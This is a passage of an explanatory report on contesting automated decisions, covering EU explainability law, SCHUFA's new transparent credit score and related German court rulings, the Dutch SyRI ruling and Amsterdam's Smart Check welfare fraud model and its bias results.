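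A person can also present facts that the model never considered. If software flags a student for cheating, the student could produce early drafts and handwritten notes. The loan applicant might show that she missed the payment while she was in hospital and that her insurer has since paid it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra facts would not cause an ideal model to make more mistakes on average. But a real lender has no model that includes hospital stays, so somebody has to judge how much the new fact matters, and in practice the two sides would have to negotiate.

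The remaining kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models produce different results for the same person. Building a machine learning model involves many choices that have little to do with lending, including the random numbers that start the training. Suppose a bank builds 100 models that differ only in such choices and are about equally accurate. The bank would refuse the applicant using 70 of them and approve her using the other 30.

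If the right decision was to approve her, 70 percent of the models are wrong about her. If it was to refuse her, 30 percent are wrong. Either way, the process had at least a 30 percent chance of producing a model that gets her case wrong. In general:

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share of models that approve and the share that refuse

The formula assumes that her data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. The 30 percent is the risk before the bank picks a model, not the probability that her refusal was wrong. If refusing her was right, the model that refused her made no mistake, however many others disagreed. The split shows that her result depended partly on chance, which seems a strong reason for a human to review it but a weaker one for simply reversing it. Agreement among all 100 models would not prove much either, since they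 could all have learned the same mistake from the same data.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to all three. The case is strongest for wrong data, because Article 15 lets people see their data and Article 16 lets them correct it. The claim for new facts can rest on the right to express a point of view under Article 22(3). The GDPR does not mention disagreement between models, so that claim depends on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and of Recital 71, under which organisations should keep the risk of errors low. The Court of Justice has not gone that far. Banks would also object to the cost of training and vetting many models when they intend to use only one.

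### How legal experts judged the explanations

State and colleagues asked experts on the GDPR and automated decisions what they thought of common explanation methods. They contacted about 30 experts, received nine completed questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts imagined they were legal advisers to a bank whose black-box model had refused two customers, one correctly and one by mistake. They saw SHAP explanations of the whole model and of the individual decisions, counterfactuals from the program DiCE, and pairs of rules from the program LORE showing why a customer was refused and what would have led to approval.

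A small majority of the experts considered the DiCE counterfactuals suitable for contesting a decision. Opinions were evenly divided on SHAP's explanations of individual decisions, and nobody who saw LORE's rules clearly endorsed them for this purpose. The experts found SHAP's overview of the whole model inadequate, partly because it gave customers no information about their own cases.

They were more doubtful that customers could use the explanations to check whether a decision was lawful and fair. Most thought the counterfactuals were inadequate for that. One wrote that they seemed "great to make a customer happy" because they offered a way to improve, but could not easily see how to use them to assess the risk of discrimination. This fits the distinction between recourse and contestation, and suggests that lawyers would not find the court's example sufficient in every case.

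The experts' answers were much the same whether the bank had refused the customer correctly or by mistake. Several said they needed to know how the model worked in either case. Only six people judged DiCE, so the small majority in its favour could easily have gone the other way, and no real customer tried to contest a decision. The study is better evidence of what lawyers find missing from explanations than of which method is best.

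### Duties under other EU laws

Two newer laws also require explanations. The revised Consumer Credit Directive covers loans to consumers, and EU countries had to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) distinguishes duties under the Act to the organisations that use a system from duties to the people affected.

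| Law | Who must explain | To whom | Decisions covered | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The organisation responsible for the automated decision, which can be a credit bureau | The person affected | Fully automated decisions with significant effects, in any field | The procedure and principles applied; usually also human intervention and a chance to contest |
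| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The lender | The loan applicant | Credit checks that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks; a chance to respond; a review |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The company that supplies the system | The organisation that uses it | Uses of high-risk AI systems | Instructions on the system's abilities, limits and outputs; a design that lets people oversee it |
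| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation that uses the system | The person affected | Decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if they have significant adverse effects | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

The Consumer Credit Directive gives a refused borrower the most protection. It applies whenever the credit check involves automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having a loan officer approve each result. It also requires a review of the decision, which an applicant with new facts would need. But it would not have helped CK, because paying a monthly fee for a phone service is not borrowing.

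Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so a case like CK's could fall under it. But Article 86 places the duty on an organisation that both uses the AI system and makes the decision. D&B ran the assessment and the phone company refused the contract, so each could argue that the duty belonged to the other. The Act may not cover a points table if people wrote its rules by hand, whereas the GDPR and the directive apply to any automated processing of personal data.

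Article 86 adds nothing where other EU law already gives people the same right. It is likely to be most useful in fields such as hiring and education when a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI system, because the GDPR's right to an explanation may not apply to those decisions.

Regulation 2026/1744 amended Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates, and postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. Those duties, including Articles 13 and 14, are in Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. If the delay covered only Chapter III, that date would stand, and people could already request explanations from organisations whose suppliers do not yet have to provide instructions for interpreting the system. An organisation might answer that no Annex III system legally counts as high-risk until the classification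 rules apply, and those rules are also in Chapter III. Until December 2027, a refused borrower would be safer relying on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive.

### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues tried to work out which explanation methods would best meet the Act's requirements. They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity, then weighted each property by how strongly they thought an article required it. For Article 86, a method's score is the average of three parts:

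score = (faithfulness + robustness + simplicity) / 3

An explanation is robust if small changes in the data or deliberate manipulation do not greatly alter it. Converted to a scale with a maximum of 1, SHAP's scores were 1.00 for faithfulness, 0.80 for robustness and 0.60 for simplicity. This gives 0.80 overall, the highest score for Article 86. Anchors came next with 0.68. The same calculation gives 0.67 for DiCE's counterfactuals and 0.40 for LIME. DiCE lost marks mainly because it can produce different counterfactuals each time it runs. SHAP also came first for Articles 13 and 14, with 0.84.

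The ranking depends on the quality of its ratings. ChatGPT supplied the initial estimates, and the researchers changed every one after reviewing the literature. They say the scores can help engineers choose a method but do not prove that it complies with the law. SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness is generous, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values cannot reliably show what would happen if an input changed. The Court of Justice suggested giving people this information under the GDPR, so a company that chose SHAP for its high score could still struggle to answer CK's question.

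None of the ten methods can supply everything Article 86 requires. They analyse how a model turns data into an output, but the person affected by a decision is also entitled to know what role the output played in it. If a loan officer saw a score of 52 and refused the applicant, only the lender can say whether the officer considered anything else.

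## SCHUFA: from a secret score to a published one

If a credit bureau scores people with a short points table and publishes it, people can calculate their own scores, so the bureau doesn't need SHAP or counterfactual software to explain the scores. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, introduced such a table on 17 March 2026, after keeping its method secret for decades.

SCHUFA is a private company founded in 1927 so that businesses could share information on how reliably customers paid. According to *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026), it holds data on about 68 million people, and around 11,000 banks, shops, phone companies and energy suppliers can consult its records. Someone with a poor score can be refused a loan, a flat, a phone contract or the option of paying by invoice.

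### The secret score

Until 2026 SCHUFA calculated its scores from about 250 pieces of data. *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas) lists six scores for different industries, including separate ones for savings banks and mail-order companies. SCHUFA also offered consumers a "base score" as a general guide, but it did not match the scores companies used. Blasek (2025) notes that more than 100 of the criteria were partly hard to explain.

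In 2014 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, allowed SCHUFA to treat the weights in its credit score as a trade secret. People could find out what data SCHUFA held about them, but not how much each item counted. The federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv) objected in *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitätsscoring* (2023) that nobody could tell how the stored information had affected their score. Secrecy also made rumours possible. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, a consumer advice centre, mentions a suspicion that the score might depend partly on how many times a person had divorced and the make of their car.

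### When a score is a decision

Refused customers had trouble finding anyone to complain to. Banks referred them to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA replied that it only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) compares this to a game of ping-pong.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with that defence in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. The court held that SCHUFA's score could itself be the automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the bank would have owed her an explanation without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it. The rule later also covered D&B.

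SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions to the GDPR's ban on such decisions, and it had to explain them, a duty the court later spelled out in CK's case. The woman's case went back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which decided in December 2025 that SCHUFA had not told her enough. According to IHK Saarland, a regional chamber of commerce, the Wiesbaden court wanted SCHUFA to explain the procedures and principles it had actually applied to her. The court ordered the data protection authority to intervene but let the authority choose how.

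According to Blasek, SCHUFA says its push for transparency began in 2022, before the EU ruling. Huertas notes that some commentators think the court's rulings made greater openness unavoidable. Both could be true if SCHUFA began the reform voluntarily and the rulings then prevented it from backing out.

### Twelve criteria and their points

The new score runs from 100 to 999 and is the sum of a person's points on twelve criteria. SCHUFA calls it the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. Consumers can see it in a free online account, and companies that use it see the same number. If someone has an unresolved payment default, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells the company about the default instead.

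Consider two imaginary people who have never missed a payment. A teacher has had the same flat and the same bank for 20 years and the same credit card for 15. A nurse moved to Germany six months ago. Two banks turned him down, some weeks apart, before a third gave him a current account with an overdraft and a credit card last month. Both rent their homes and have no loans. SCHUFA's table gives them these points:

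| Criterion | Possible points | Teacher | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | 264 | 264 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 to 69 | 69 | 0 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 to 81 | 81 | 0 |
| Time at current address | 0 to 94 | 94 | 0 |
| Age of newest credit line | 0 to 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Applications for current accounts and credit cards, and new contracts, in the past year | 0 to 117 | 117 | 0 |
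| Enquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0 to 99 | 99 | 99 |
| New instalment loans in the past year | 0 to 66 | 66 | 66 |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0 to 61 | 61 | 61 |
| Record on instalment loans | 0 to 19 | 9 | 9 |
| Mortgage or guarantee | 0 to 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity check | 0 to 38 | 38 | 38 |
| **Total** | **100 to 999** | **934** | **573** |

The nurse can see where the 361-point gap comes from. He loses 244 points because he has no long history with a bank, a card or an address, and 117 because he had to apply three times. He can also see that the applications will stop counting after a year, but that he will need 20 years at one address to get all 94 points for it.

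Anyone can also use the table to compare how different events affect a score. Suppose the teacher had left a phone bill unpaid and settled it two years ago. She would get 152 points for payment defaults instead of 264, and her total would be 822. If she had always paid but had just moved to another city, she would lose 94 points, nearly as many as for the unpaid bill, and her total would be 840. The bill would stop affecting her score three years after she settled it, long before she could regain all the points for her address.

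With the unpaid bill on her record, she would still be far ahead of the nurse. He would have 690 points if he had lost none for his applications, and would still trail her. This ranking might be right if recent arrivals fail to pay more often than settled people who once defaulted. Readers can't check that from the points table, because it contains SCHUFA's weights but no evidence for them.

### What simplification did to accuracy

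Cutting the score's inputs from about 250 pieces of data to twelve criteria could have made it worse at predicting who will pay. Rudin's short rule lists, which predicted as accurately as COMPAS, suggest that simplifying a score doesn't have to make it less accurate. SCHUFA says the new score still predicts well and cites tests by its corporate customers, who have been able to try it since April 2025. Huertas repeats this claim without giving accuracy figures and advises financial firms to check whether twelve criteria are enough for their own lending.

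Those customers have good reason to test the score carefully, because they lose money when borrowers default. They have less reason to look for people the score wrongly marks as risky, since a lender rarely finds out that someone it refused would have repaid. Banks also need their supervisor's approval before switching to the new score, but banking supervisors are mainly concerned with whether banks are financially sound.

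SCHUFA sorts scores into classes such as "excellent", "good" and "acceptable". It reports that with the new score, 83 percent of people stay in the same class, 9 percent move up and 8 percent move down, most commonly from "excellent" to "good". These figures compare the new score with the old one, so they don't show how accurate either is. If both predict about equally well, the class of 17 percent of people depends on which one SCHUFA uses. Freiesleben and colleagues treat that kind of disagreement as evidence that a person can use to challenge a decision.

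The effect on particular groups is harder to judge. The old score used data such as date of birth and gender. SCHUFA says that the new one ignores age, gender, origin and name. But a 22-year-old cannot have had a credit card for 15 years, so the age of a card partly indicates the age of its owner. Time at an address can be a proxy for recent immigration, as it was in the imaginary lender's formula. In response to concerns about young people, SCHUFA says that two thirds of those aged 18 to 25 have a "good" or "excellent" score, and that the new score can improve quickly.

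Testing whether the score is fair to young people and immigrants would require comparing scores with later payments. Outsiders can now reproduce any SCHUFA score, but they still cannot test its accuracy for these groups because payment histories are private. ProPublica had public court records for its test of COMPAS. The federation asks how to ensure the quality and validity of credit-scoring data and models, and leaves the question to lawmakers.

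### Complaints about a score people could see

The federation published that question in June 2026 in vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), an analysis of complaints brought to local advice centres between March and May. The centres picked out especially striking cases and described them in detail. The federation warns that such cases don't indicate how common the problems are, either among people who seek advice or in the population. They can only show what kinds of objection people still had after SCHUFA published its criteria.

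Many wanted to know why their score had fallen when nothing in their lives had changed. A man in Hesse complained that he had been upgraded under the old system a day before his score plunged under the new one. The points table shows where every point of the new score comes from, but it can't explain such a fall because the old weights were secret and SCHUFA says the two scales aren't comparable. Some people asked SCHUFA directly and received only general information about the method, or no reply.

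Others understood a criterion but rejected it, and wanted a justification for it. "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" one person asked about the points for time at an address. Another objected that the credit card criterion seemed to reward living on credit and penalise people who had never needed a card. Several had changed banks or phone companies to save money and resented losing points for it.

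One man had more than 300,000 euros available and no debts, yet scored 695. The score doesn't reflect his wealth because none of the twelve criteria measures income or savings. Banks often check income separately, but a shop that relies on the score alone might treat him as a worse customer than someone with far less money and an older bank account.

A case from Lower Saxony is more encouraging about transparency. A man noticed that SCHUFA had the wrong date for his move to his current address. Under the old system he might have thought the error harmless, but now he could see from the published table that the date affected his points, which gave him a reason to contest his score. He still depended on SCHUFA to make the correction easy. It would correct the date only if he paid for an official certificate of residence and sent it in, and it did not tell him where the wrong date had come from.

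SCHUFA defends the disputed criteria on its website. It regards a credit card as a sign that a bank trusts the customer, but argues that only time can show whether the customer uses it responsibly. A card therefore earns no points in its first six months and the full 81 after 15 years. SCHUFA also says that no single criterion decides the score. To avoid punishing people who compare offers, it counts several bank enquiries within 28 days as one. It says it is working on the problem of people losing points when they change providers.

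This gives a reason for the rule, which is more than COMPAS's developer gave Loomis. But the argument is so general that it would equally support giving 40 points for an old credit card instead of 81. Showing why the figure is 81 would require data on how often people with old and new cards fail to pay.

Some people told the centres that they felt pressure to arrange their contracts around the score. This is a predictable effect of publishing it, and SCHUFA presents the ability to influence one's score as an advantage. Changing one's score helps lenders only when the change also makes a person more likely to pay. That is probably true of settling a debt but not of keeping an unused credit card because of its age.

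### The judgments of October 2026

Consumers and companies see the same score only if the company has switched to the new one. About a quarter of the companies that bought SCHUFA's industry scores had switched by March 2026, and SCHUFA expected half to do so by the end of the year. The old scores remain available until the end of 2028. Christine Steffen, an adviser at a consumer centre in North Rhine-Westphalia, told Jäger that people therefore cannot be sure which score a company is using or how SCHUFA calculated it. Consumers still depend on their right to an explanation for the old scores.

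Four people had tried to use that right. In 2023 SCHUFA sent each a letter listing the scores it had passed to companies over the previous twelve months. According to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026), the letters included the estimated probability that the recipient would pay and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. The four wanted to know how SCHUFA arrived at these ratings and how much each one counted. In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Dresden largely agreed with them.

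On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back for a new hearing. *SCHUFA vor Gericht* (Hesse, 2026) points out that, for now, SCHUFA does not have to tell the four claimants anything more. SCHUFA celebrated a win, but the written reasons are much less favourable to it, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026).

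The court held that SCHUFA owes a detailed explanation only if a score decided whether a company would deal with someone. Dresden had not established this for each score and must now do so. The duty may not cover the base score at all, because SCHUFA calculated it only for consumers to look at. The four also have to rewrite two parts of their requests that the court considered too vague.

Where a score did decide the matter, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings. SCHUFA had argued in general terms that this would reveal a protected algorithm, but the court rejected the argument. The argument is hard to reconcile with the EU ruling in CK's case, because a court or data protection authority has nothing to weigh if a company simply declares its whole method secret. The protection SCHUFA had had since 2014 no longer covers scores that decide contracts.

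The court also made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. If SCHUFA sends a company a score and the company turns the customer down shortly afterwards, courts should presume that the score was the reason. Six higher regional courts had demanded more proof. Hubrig calls this presumption the "lightning and thunder" rule and considers it the progressive part of the judgments, since a refused customer has no access to a bank's internal files.

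Austria's highest administrative court also requires an actual decision, but Germans can now more easily show that one was made. SCHUFA's letters list the scores it has sent out, with dates, so a customer who was refused can compare the date of a score with the date of the refusal.

Hubrig's main objection is that people can demand the details only after the score has harmed them. They cannot check in advance whether the method might shut them out, so the right to information only helps them limit the damage. This is a fair criticism of the rule for old scores. With the new score, the nurse can add up his points before he applies for anything, a check the court would not give him. But SCHUFA publishes voluntarily, so he has to trust it to continue.

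A few weeks before the October judgments, Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, accused Germany's civil courts of mostly keeping their old views on credit scoring despite the EU rulings and finding new arguments for them. The judgments depart from that pattern on secrecy and proof, but the four people who went to court still have no further explanation.

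### Section 37a

Since 20 November 2026, Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which replaced an older provision on scoring, has also restricted the data that credit scores may use. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) lists age, sex, name, bank account movements and address data among the inputs no longer allowed. Section 37a also sets conditions for counting unpaid debts.

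The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) gives the joint reading of Germany's data protection authorities, published six days after the section took effect. They regard § 37a as an exception to the GDPR's ban on automated decisions, permitting scoring that meets its conditions. It therefore applies directly only where a score effectively determines the decision. If a loan officer treats the score as one factor among several, the bureau and the bank need another legal basis for using the data. The authorities still expect them to take the section's lists into account when they weigh their own interests against the customer's or ask whether they need the data.

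Banning an input does not remove its proxies. The nurse's younger colleagues will still lose points for having new bank accounts and new cards, even though SCHUFA says its new score already leaves out age, sex and name. The ban on address data could matter more, depending on how courts read it. If it covers only where people live, SCHUFA can keep awarding up to 94 points for time at an address. If it also covers how long they have lived there, SCHUFA will have to drop that criterion from any score that decides a contract, and the teacher could move to another city without losing points for it.

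## Welfare fraud detection in the Netherlands: the SyRI ruling and Amsterdam's explainable model

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) could mark people as possible fraudsters without telling them, whereas a customer who loses a contract because of a SCHUFA score at least knows about the refusal. SyRI linked records held by the tax office, municipalities, benefit agencies and other public bodies, and searched them for signs of benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. A court ruled against it in 2020 because of its secrecy. By then Amsterdam had begun designing a human-readable model for checking welfare applications.

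### How SyRI worked

From 2014, Dutch law let the minister of social affairs run SyRI on 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property and housing. After a group of public bodies requested a project, the system replaced names with codes, linked the files and gave points for each risk indicator it found, with more points for less probable ones. A case that scored too few points was dropped. Analysts at the ministry's inspectorate reviewed the decoded records of the remaining cases and discarded false alarms. The minister then issued a "risk report" on each person who seemed worth investigating. The report could not be the only basis for a penalty, but it could stay on file for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask for it.

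The government gave a few examples of indicators, such as having several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time. It kept the actual indicators and the rest of the model secret. It announced each project in the official gazette, but the law did not require it to notify the people whose data it used, or even those it reported. They could ask whether the register contained a report about them, if they had some reason to suspect it.

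### Why the law failed

Civil rights groups, a national council of benefit recipients and two writers sued the state, and a trade union federation joined them. The court ruled on 5 February 2020 in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (The Hague District Court, 2020). Article 8 of the convention protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only on a legal basis, for a legitimate purpose, and as far as is necessary in a democratic society. To meet the last condition, it must strike a fair balance between the public benefit and the intrusion.

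The court agreed that fighting fraud was a pressing social need. It did not require proof in advance that SyRI caught fraudsters, and it did not object to risk profiles as such. But it ruled against the law for failing to balance the fight against fraud fairly with privacy, largely because of what the government had kept secret.

The government said that SyRI used a simple decision tree and did not learn from data by itself. The Hague District Court could not verify this because the government had withheld the model from the judges too. The government said it did so because people who knew the indicators could change their behaviour to avoid them. That concern is partly justified for the garages, but it doesn't explain why a court could not see the indicators.

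The judges found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report based on unknown indicators. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges also saw a risk that the system would discriminate by linking fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. Without access to the model, they could not assess whether the safeguards against this were adequate. The analysts' check for false alarms did not reassure them, because how analysts made the final selection was also secret.

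The court also criticised how much data SyRI could use. It could hardly imagine any personal data that was excluded, and no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all the files it linked. The court declared that the SyRI legislation had no binding effect.

Wisconsin's judges let courts go on using COMPAS although they knew as little about it as the judges in The Hague knew about SyRI. In The Hague, the government had to justify its intrusion into private life, so the judges' lack of information counted against it. The court found that nobody could check whether SyRI discriminated, but did not find that it did. It held that the law needed either insight into the model or other legal safeguards to make up for the lack of it. A new law might therefore satisfy Article 8 while keeping some indicators secret from the public, if an independent body examined them.

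### The childcare benefits scandal

A separate scandal did more to make Dutch people distrust fraud detection. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes. Officials treated dual nationality as a risk factor, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), which covers a parliamentary inquiry. An algorithm helped build the risk profiles. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

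In March 2021, I&O Research's *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties* (2021) found that the scandal had damaged trust in government in 71 percent of cases, more than the handling of either the pandemic or the gas drilling in Groningen. Curaçao Chronicle's *Much less confidence in Dutch politics after allowance scandal, stalling formation* (2021) reports figures from SCP, a government research institute, showing that the share of people who gave the government a passing grade fell from two thirds in October 2020 to 46 percent in April 2021.

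People blamed the decline in trust on the stalled talks on forming a new government as well as on the scandal. Ipsos (2021) found no single clear reason for the decline and noted that trust had been unusually high early in the pandemic. Trust has kept falling since. The share of people who trust parliament dropped from 53 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in 2025, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Trust in politicians and parliament in 2025 at lowest level since 2012* (2026). Trust in local government was about 55 percent in both years.

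### Amsterdam's alternative

Amsterdam began work on Smart Check in 2019. The model was meant to decide which welfare applications needed an investigation, a choice caseworkers had been making. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants and in some cases visit their homes unannounced, all while they wait for money they need. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. They estimated that Smart Check could save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

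Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, studied the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Their article, which the Pulitzer Center republished as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), tells the story through the people involved. Lighthouse Reports published the statistics in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

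The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of interpretable model that learns from data but keeps the effect of each input separate. It adds up one curve per input:

total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

In this formula, b is a starting value, x₁ to x₁₅ are an applicant's data, and each f is a curve that gives the points for every possible value of one input. The second line turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. The curves can rise steeply, level off or fall again, unlike the straight lines in the imaginary lender's formula, where every extra thousand euros of income added the same 2 points.

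The curves start flat. The program builds a very small decision tree that uses only one input to correct a little of the model's error, then does the same for the next input, cycling through all of them many times. This technique is called boosting. Since each tree uses a single input, the trees for that input add up to one curve, which the developers can plot. They can also let the program add terms for chosen pairs of inputs whose combined effect the separate curves miss, and show each pair as a coloured grid. Fifteen inputs form 105 pairs, so a readable model can include only a few of them.

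Suppose a much smaller model of this kind gave an applicant these points:

| Input | Applicant's data | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | −0.40 |
| Addresses on file | 3 | +0.50 |
| Assets | €4,000 | +0.30 |
| Earlier welfare benefits | Yes | −0.10 |
| **Total** | | **0.30** |

A total of 0.30 gives a risk score of 0.57. Amsterdam's threshold was 0.56, so this applicant would face an investigation. If the curve for addresses gave 0 points to someone with one address, the total would be −0.20 and the score 0.45, and the application would go through. A caseworker can read all this from the curves, including the effect of changing an input, without SHAP or LIME.

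The curves still need careful reading. If two inputs are correlated, the program can divide their joint effect somewhat arbitrarily between their curves. The curve for addresses would show only that people with several addresses had more errors in past files, not whether that is a good reason to suspect someone.

### Inputs and training data

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The Fraud Scorecard, an older tool that Amsterdam had used, counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

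The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, warned that it could pick up old prejudices from them. If investigators had been wrong more often about one ethnic group, the model could learn that this group commits more fraud. The city admitted that deciding which past cases had deserved investigation was partly subjective. The training files also differed from the applications the model would assess, because more than half of them were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people in practice.

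### What benefit recipients objected to

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council's members, up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare. Officials presented Smart Check to them in the autumn of 2021, about two years after the work began. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the reporters.

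Two more meetings did not persuade the members, and in March 2022 they advised the city to stop. openresearch.amsterdam, a website with the city's own account of the project, lists their objections:

- using inputs such as year of birth to predict wrongdoing was discriminatory;
- processing so much personal data to catch a small share of irregular applications was disproportionate (the members put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3 percent);
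- the city was using algorithms on people's data without enough transparency or democratic control.

The developers removed age and cut the number of inputs, but they continued developing the model. The members had been asked to comment on a system, and they said the city should not have one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought they would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system and they feared another scandal. That fear was understandable among people who depend on welfare, a year after the government had fallen. Research on procedural justice suggests that people are more willing to accept a decision when they have a say in it. Here the recipients had a say over the inputs but not over whether the city would use the model, and they continued to oppose it.

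Elected politicians had even less influence. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green city councillor, learned of Smart Check in March 2023, after years of development and shortly before the pilot. She felt officials were informing the council instead of asking it to decide.

### A choice of fairness measure

In May 2022 the city tested its first model on applications from the previous year. Investigators then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the first model:

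| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate: share flagged among people whose applications needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model treated non-Dutch applicants about 30 percent worse by that measure and 70 percent worse by the false positive rate, which an applicant who has done nothing wrong would probably care more about. Dutch applicants fared worse by the last measure. The measures conflict for the same reason as in the COMPAS dispute, and reading the model's curves would not have helped the city choose between them.

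The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men, even though it did not use nationality or gender. The city then applied the same test to its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

### Reweighting the past

The developers corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the files cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found serious errors in 40 of the Western files and 60 of the non-Western ones. The developers could bring the weighted error rate to 50% in both groups by counting each non-Western file with errors as 0.83 of a case and each one without as 1.25, with the weights reversed for Western files. An input that mainly indicated a non-Western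 background would then no longer help the model predict errors, and its curve would flatten.

In tests before the pilot, the corrected model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. But the developers had not tried to correct other differences, and men were still at a disadvantage. The gap between full-time parents and people without children grew. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also grew.

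Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, predicted this kind of problem. He wrote to officials that equal results for migrants overall would not guarantee equal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain postcodes. Each further split leaves fewer people in each group, which makes bias harder to detect.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The differences between groups reversed:

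| Process | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First model | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Little difference between Western and non-Western applicants | Still wrongly flagged men more often |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

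Lighthouse Reports found that the model also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was hardly any better than caseworkers at identifying applications that warranted investigation. The number of investigations probably rose because the model had learned from files in which more than half the applicants had problems, so a threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. Nobody has found a similarly simple explanation for the reversal of the bias.

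Some of the reversal may have been chance. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The difference is 22 percent but only 18 people, and a gap at least that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. De Koning wanted to continue testing for about another 12 months, which was reasonable with numbers this small. The same uncertainty meant that the city could not honestly say the model was fair.

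The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the test for bias was inconclusive. The page gives no figures. It is also unclear what the city could compare the model with. The journalists' article describes caseworkers reviewing the same applications alongside the model, but their methodology says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which ruled out a direct comparison. The journalists' version seems better supported because they published the counts behind it. The accounts differ less on discrimination, since neither gives the city grounds to rule it out.

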